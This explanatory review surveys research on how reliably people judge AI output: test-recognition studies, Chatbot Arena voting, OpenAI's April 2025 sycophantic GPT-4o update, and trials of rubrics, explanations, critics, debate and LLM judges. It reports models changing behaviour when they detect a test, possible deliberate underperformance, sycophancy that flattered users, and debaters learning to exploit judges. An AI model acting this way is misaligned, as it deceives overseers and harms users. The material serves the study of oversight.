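Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used the last method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model answered up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The researchers summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

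The 12 models in the study scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family, with 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.87 for Google and 0.83 for OpenAI. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

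The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Every model rated ordinary conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models, and differences between writers explained about 11% of the variation in scores for ordinary conversations. Models that seem to recognize a test may therefore be partly recognizing a writing style.

How often models mention a test unprompted varies much more. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates,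 but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines "evaluation faking" as cases in which a model recognises a test and, without being instructed to, changes its behaviour in a way that affects the result. The definition excludes cases in which a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, and it does not require any intention to deceive.

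They gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each with a role-play prompt designed to get around refusals. Another model read the reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned a test. The table shows four of the models under four conditions. The first figure is the share of safe responses, and the figure in brackets is the share in which the reasoning mentioned a test.

| | No hint | Full details of the test | Encouragement to consider whether it is a test | The same, plus a record of the last five test items |
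|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 62% (14%) | 93% (55%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 6% (13%) | 92% (97%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 2% (55%) | 7% (92%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% (1%) | 21% (9%) | 5% (5%) | 44% (14%) |

The first two models fit the researchers' main conclusion, that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. The other two show why recognition and behaviour need to be measured separately. With a record of earlier test items, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the test in 92% of cases but gave safe responses to only 7% of the requests. Qwen2.5-32B became much safer although it seldom mentioned a test.

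The record of earlier items may have made models cautious for another reason, since it showed them a series of harmful requests. In another condition, the researchers kept the record but falsely told the models they were not being tested. Mistral Large then mentioned a test in only 6% of cases, down from 97%, yet 72% of its responses were still safe. Fan and colleagues interpret this as resistance to misleading information. It could equally mean that much of the caution did not depend on recognising a test.

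Later studies differ on how much recognition matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on what open-weight models then did, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises other experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which changed how often models complied with harmful requests. These interventions are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but the size of the effect clearly differs between models.

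The change does not have to make a model look safer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, or may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

### The effect on expert and non-expert testers

Expert reviewers cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of certain requests in ordinary use. During testing, it recognises 60% of those requests as tests, whatever their content, and refuses them all, so only 8% of its answers are harmful. A lay reviewer who misses half of the harmful answers will report a rate of 4%, and an expert who catches all of them will report 8%. The expert makes no reviewing errors, but the reported rate is still 12 percentage points below the rate in ordinary use. Several experts could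 agree with each other and judge every answer correctly, and still underestimate how often the model gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

None of these studies compares how easily models recognise tests written by experts and tests written by lay people. Li and colleagues compare benchmarks with one another and with ordinary conversations, but do not group the tests by their writers' expertise.

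## Public votes and user feedback on deployed systems

In the training experiments, researchers chose the reviewers and controlled how the model learned from them. Once a system is in use, the public judges it, and developers can see the results and respond. Two unusually well-documented cases are Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025.

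### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one scoring guide consistently. The site began as an academic project in April 2023, became a company called LMArena in 2025 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. It had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

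Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *m* a strength *ξ*_m. The probability that voters prefer model *m* to model *n* is

P(*m* beats *n*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*ξ*_n − *ξ*_m))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A wins 75% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. A's strength is then ln 3 = 1.10 above B's, and B's is ln 1.5 = 0.41 above C's. Adding these differences gives A odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 against C, or an 82% chance of winning, even if no visitor has compared the two. On the usual published scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, which puts A 191 points above B and 261 above C.

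The calculation assumes that a single strength score for each model can account for voters' choices. If voters prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will fit their preferences.

Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This agreement supports using the ranking to measure which answers people prefer, but a vote does not record whether the preferred answer was correct.

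### Length and formatting

Lay readers' liking for polished text shows up in the votes too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, estimated how much of each model's score came from the look of its answers. For each vote, the researchers calculated the relative difference in length:

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

They did the same for headings, bold text and lists, and added these differences to the Bradley-Terry calculation with a coefficient for each.

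Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while those for the three kinds of formatting ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of the time. Lists had a larger coefficient, 0.111, before the researchers controlled for length, probably because answers with lists tend to be long.

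| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The adjustment may also discount some real quality. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and often better, and the effects of length and quality cannot be separated from the votes alone. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

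### Private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some developers had an unfair advantage on the site. They found that developers could test several private versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. They counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

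Testing many versions can raise the published score in two ways, one of which is luck. If 27 identical versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between those two results.

Arena replied that the margins of error of those two scores overlap, so nothing suggests that the site treated the copies differently. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism that a developer could publish the higher score. Arena's better argument is that the gain from a lucky score shrinks as new votes arrive. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains but is hard to rely on. The paper reports about 100 points from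 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

The other way is to find the version that voters like best, and that gain does not fade. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, though these margins of error also overlap. Arena replied that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement. The claim about gains is true only if everything that wins votes counts as an improvement.

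Developers can also train on what visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data improves a model's results with that judge, but only suggests that it would improve results with human voters.

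Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private versions. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 did not go that far. It explicitly allows every developer to test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. If a company releases a model that it tested this way, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier ones, since new voters have no reason to favour the luckiest version, but they don't prevent developers from selecting for whatever voters happen to like.

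### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed it was the model they could download. The downloadable version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had been winning votes.

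LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules. Digital Watch reports that the experimental version's answers in those comparisons were consistently longer and more engaging.

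Voters were asked which answer they preferred, and they may well have preferred the cheerful one, so they did not necessarily make a mistake. It was a mistake to treat their votes as evidence about a different model, or about qualities such as accuracy that they had not been asked to judge. The published comparisons also don't show how many votes the emojis and extra length gained, because nobody asked people to compare the same content with and without them.

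### Expert questions and factual accuracy

In November 2025 the site added a separate ranking, Arena Expert, based on the most demanding 5.5% of questions. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking for 139 models. Two models that were almost level in general were far apart on expert questions:

| | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
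| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, Opus should win 49% of general votes against Grok and 65% of votes on expert questions. Models that reason at length before answering also scored higher on expert questions than in general, by a median of 15 points, while other models scored lower by a median of 9.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the site identifies expert questions by their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need. This method doesn't check the voter's qualifications, so a student who pastes in a hard exam question can be counted as an expert. Hard questions may also separate good models from mediocre ones whoever is voting. Specialists and lay people would have to vote on the same answers to isolate the effect of expertise.

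In July 2026, Arena compared votes with factual accuracy by having AI search agents check more than 2 million claims from models' answers, after calibrating the agents against claims with verified labels. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would include at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share is likely lower, but voters will still see false claims often.

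Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual. Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave factual accuracy more weight. Preference scores had risen at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. The measure is biased because it never penalises a model for making no factual claims. It also compares models' overall scores, so it does not show how often people voted for the less accurate of two answers.

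By late 2026 the site had added several rankings that depend less on visitors' opinions. The factual ranking began as an option that visitors had to switch on. In October Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which examines 90,000 sessions of real work by AI agents for failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that never happened. Another new method, described in Arena's *Product Changelog*, still relies on visitors' opinions but replaces voters with reward models trained on their past votes.

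### OpenAI's April 2025 update

ChatGPT's users mostly rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, without the second answer that Arena's voters have for comparison. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this feedback contributed to an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

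OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable answers.

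The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company's other evidence about how the model behaved was mixed:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some thought the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style |

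The in-house testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, so they were experts on whether a model behaves as the company intends. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag it in their hands-on testing.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the update. Its test results were good and trial users liked it, but some testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it, mainly because of the trial users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

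The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how strong a tester's doubts must be to stop a release, which was the difficult part of the April decision.

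### What the update shows about reviewers

In this episode, a small group of specialists noticed something that a trial with users did not reveal. The episode is also consistent with laboratory evidence that training a model on users' approval can teach it to please them in ways that harm them. It is weak evidence about how reliable either group is.

How well testers' unease predicts a bad update depends on how often they also felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If some testers had found four of them slightly off, their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI does not report how often testers had such doubts, and it went back to their comments only because the release had failed.

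The trial users may also have answered accurately what they were asked, since someone can sincerely enjoy a flattering reply and click thumbs-up. The harm comes from receiving many such replies, or from acting on one, and a click on a single reply cannot measure that. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

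User feedback also helped expose the problem within two days of the full release, when OpenAI treated it as a warning to investigate. The company had earlier used feedback as a score to maximise, which was one cause of the failure.

### Whether a rating expresses a settled judgement

So far, a click or a vote has counted as a sign of what the person prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that there is sometimes no preference behind it. People asked to rate something usually give a rating, whether or not they have an opinion. The researchers distinguish four kinds of response:

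- A non-attitude is a rating from someone with no real opinion.
- A constructed preference is an opinion the person forms on the spot, which depends on what they happen to notice.
- A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a careless reading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same when the question comes up again.

To look for the first three, they used two existing collections of ratings on scales from 0 to 100. In one, PRISM, some people had rated the same reply to the same message more than once. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

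The researchers classed 25 of 44 such cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The 44 cases included only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so these figures do not show that most ratings reflect no real opinion. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which messages could reasonably inspire an opinion.

The other collection, PluriHarms, asked people to rate how harmful various requests were. When people rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, their ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

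The consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency, which would not average out like random noise. The rating scale may explain part of this pattern, though. If a person rates every dangerous request between 90 and 100, their ratings cannot differ by 15 points, so strict raters will look consistent however carelessly they read. The study does not show that the stricter verdicts were more accurate, and the researchers say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

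Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect stable preferences. Evidence from Chatbot Arena supports this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

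The same voters became harsher over time, so new arrivals do not fully explain the change. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues think better models elsewhere had raised everyone's expectations. They identified voters by internet address, which several people can share, and their data did not include the questions themselves. Visitors may have started asking harder questions in ways that the controls for language, topic and difficulty did not capture.

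A thumbs-down is closer to a "both are bad" vote than to a choice between two answers. If the standards of ChatGPT's users rise too, an unchanged model will get more thumbs-downs each month, and a developer could mistake the increase for a fault in the model. A reward model trained on several years of these clicks would also combine ratings that users made by different standards.

### Limits of evidence from the field

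The people in these records chose to take part. Arena's visitors decide whether to visit, what to ask and whether to vote, and as of January 2024, 77% of their conversations were in English. The setting can also affect how people vote. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons. The questions in these comparisons were longer and harder than usual, and according to the changelog, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both preferences.

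Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can misrepresent how many users are satisfied, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates. If a chatbot satisfies half of its users, and 4% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up while 2% of the others click thumbs-down, two-thirds of the clicks will be positive. If the developer then gets more of the satisfied users to click, the positive share will rise even though no more users are satisfied.

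Neither record has reference labels for individual verdicts, so neither can give a false approval rate. Arena could get closer to measuring one than anyone else has, because it has people's votes and its own checks of the claims in about 130,000 text comparisons. It would need to report how often people chose the answer with more false claims, and whether they did so more often when that answer was longer.

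Several things changed at once in each case. Meta's experimental model differed from the public one in length, tone and perhaps substance. OpenAI's update combined a new reward signal with changes to memory and data. OpenAI's explanation of how these changes interacted is an early assessment by the company that made the mistake. To test this explanation, OpenAI would have to retrain the April model without the thumbs-up signal and give both versions to the same users and testers. OpenAI does not describe such a comparison in its account.

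## Trials of ways to help or replace non-expert reviewers

After the April update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by its experts. Developers who cannot get enough experts have to make non-expert reviews more reliable or replace them. Researchers have tried reviewer training, scoring guides, AI explanations, AI critics, debates, LLM judges and mechanical checks. Nearly all the trials used answers from models that had not adapted to the reviewers, so a method that worked could still fail once developers train a model against it.

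### Rater training

Training teaches raters the standard they are meant to apply, usually through examples and feedback on practice ratings. It should help most when raters misunderstand the task and least when they don't know enough to see that an answer is wrong.

Many researchers train their raters, but few check whether the training worked. Kumar and colleagues' Upwork workers practised on 100 annotations, and Wen and colleagues' readers did a practice round, but neither study had an untrained group rate the same material. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, three non-experts who graded school essays received a training module, and three others who graded answers about biology did not. Because the two groups graded different material, their results do not show what effect the module had.

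A more informative trial tested guidance on how to check an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people read long answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 and research them online. One group also received structured research guidance written by GPT-4, which gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A human instructor might have given better guidance than the model under review, but the result suggests that reviewers who look things up may not find the errors.

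None of these studies used the approval of trained raters to train a model. Such a model might learn to avoid whatever the raters had learned to look for. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study looked first for obvious errors, and the wrong programs they saw after the model's training contained fewer such errors. Raters who all learn the same checklist may also miss the same errors.

### Scoring guides and simple preferences

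Scoring guides are meant to leave less to a reviewer's taste. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring guides help lawyers tell better legal work from worse. The study involved 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience, and 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with an expert-written guide or compared them in pairs. Each answer's reference label was the level specified in those instructions.

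| | Scoring guide | Choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after combining the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the lawyers' individual preferences look more reliable than they were. A single choice matched the intended order only two-thirds of the time, but each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels, and combining them averaged out much of the random error. Combining the guide scores helped much less, because they contained little information about the level. Answers from different levels received the same score on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

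The higher-level answers also tended to be longer. To estimate how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-level answers to reverse the difference in length, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which the preferences beat chance. If that applies to all the comparisons, then without the effect of length the preferences would favor the higher-level answer only about 56% of the time, close to the guide's 54%. Yang and colleagues do not call the effect of length a bias, because good legal work may need to be longer to cover exceptions.

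The quality levels were also artificial. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, notes that the instructions changed all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a guide is better suited to detecting those differences.

Another trial is needed to show whether the result holds for non-experts, because even the least experienced participant had practised law for three years. Choosing between answers had an advantage over scoring them at every level of experience. In the first row of the table, that advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers, so it might be larger among novices. But people with no legal training might also rely more on length when choosing, and might benefit more from a guide to which clause to look for.

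The model that wrote the answers had not trained on these lawyers' judgements. If it had, writing longer answers would probably have been an easy way to get more approval.

### AI explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer a verdict and reasons they can check. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

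Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. Everyone received the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, compared with having no AI.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
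|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". The figures are percentage points, as the overall result confirms. With 10 right predictions and two wrong ones, the average change is

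(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.7

which matches the paper's overall gain for written explanations.

Much of the change came from the prediction itself. Compared with a prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)). That tradeoff could suit someone who only wants the best available diagnosis, but it is worse for a reviewer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

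Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. But the 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, and without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, so this result is weak evidence that they resisted bad advice better than lay people did. A comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more.

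Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy among either physicians or lay people.

Explanations may be more useful to specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

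The AI in Xu and colleagues' study did not learn from people's responses. Its written explanations seldom invented symptoms, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. For one harmless but irregular mole, the explanation cited the features that usually suggest melanoma. Training a model on lay people's approval would reward it for making such explanations more convincing.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads another system's work and lists possible faults. This could help a weaker reviewer because checking an objection is often easier than finding the fault unaided. For example, someone who would miss a wrong sample size can still compare two numbers once a critic points them out.

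AI critics can find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The residents in Hannover also missed many of the errors that the specialist found in the centre's answers, and the worst of those errors were omissions. Critics may therefore be least useful for finding the errors that non-specialist reviewers most need help with.

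Unlike a majority vote, pooling critics lets a single critic flag an error, which also makes false alarms more likely. If five critics each object to 10% of sound passages, and their mistakes are independent, 41% of sound passages will receive at least one objection (1 − 0.9⁵). Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the 93 errors found do not show how useful the combined list would be to a reader.

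Other researchers have checked whether critics' objections are correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. The top-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time, while three AI reviewers' points were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. An expert can discard the incorrect points, but a lay reviewer may be unable to identify them.

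Researchers therefore need to test separately whether critics improve people's verdicts. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a suitable trial but reports no results. Fifty students would first review a paper alone, then either receive AI feedback or continue unaided for the same amount of time. The researchers would count the major problems the students found and the false ones they raised.

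Nobody had tried to hide the errors in Litvak's papers from the critics. A model trained to avoid objections might make fewer errors, or it might leave out anything that would reveal them.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. The judge may not know the subject, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, often a wrong one, and the judge can ask it questions.

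The early successes came from tasks where the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. With consultancy, stronger models made the judges less accurate.

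In those experiments, debate gave judges passages from a text they had not seen. A reviewer who has the full answer but does not understand it has a different problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The five experiments recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

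| Accuracy of human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the judges had started below chance and did not end far above it. Their final accuracy of 57.6% means 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and 92 people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final gap of 9 points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

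Voting seems to have helped, although it cannot correct errors that most judges share. Discussing the debate in groups did not help, as accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. The judges' confidence was more useful. Among judges who saw a debate, answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all answers. A developer could send the less confident verdicts to an expert, but those make up 72% of all verdicts.

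The title overstates the contrast between people and AI models. The commercial AI judges started at 85% to 93% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. When Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold true or false beliefs, as the human judges did, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. The accuracy of the other three did not change significantly.

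*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy when people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, while sceptics mainly became less overconfident.

Recchia and colleagues got a null result from a simpler version of debate. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. All the participants could question an AI model that had originally answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

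People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much either group improved. Someone who accepted all of the model's original answers would have been right 75% of the time. The arguments did help when the model had been wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Reading both arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate.

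Some participants did find the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation.

None of these trials with people used debaters that had been trained on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues did not even tell the debaters what the judges believed. They cite two other experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may make a judge harder to exploit without preventing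 exploitation, and debaters may find different weaknesses in people than in AI judges.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can replace a non-expert reviewer. Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of non-experts, using experts' scores as the reference. The model received the scoring guide and the answer in one prompt. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

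| Average error | Three non-experts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| Answers about biology | 18.7% | 13.4% |

After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the researchers estimated GPT-4.1's advantage at 3.0 percentage points on essays and 1.5 on biology. Only the essay result was statistically significant. They roughly estimated that the model took less than a thousandth as much time and money as human graders. Even at crowdworker rates, people would have cost more than 400 times as much as the model.

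Three graders per task are too few to represent non-experts in general, and Dev and colleagues describe the comparison as a small pilot. School pupils wrote the essays, and an old, fairly weak model wrote the biology answers. Neither task shows how well GPT-4.1 would grade a newer model that makes subtler mistakes.

More elaborate grading methods usually did no better than the single prompt, and some did much worse. On a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 9.8% with the original guide to 43.6% after another model tried to improve the guide. Developers therefore need some expert labels to check an LLM judge, and they need to recheck it whenever they change its instructions.

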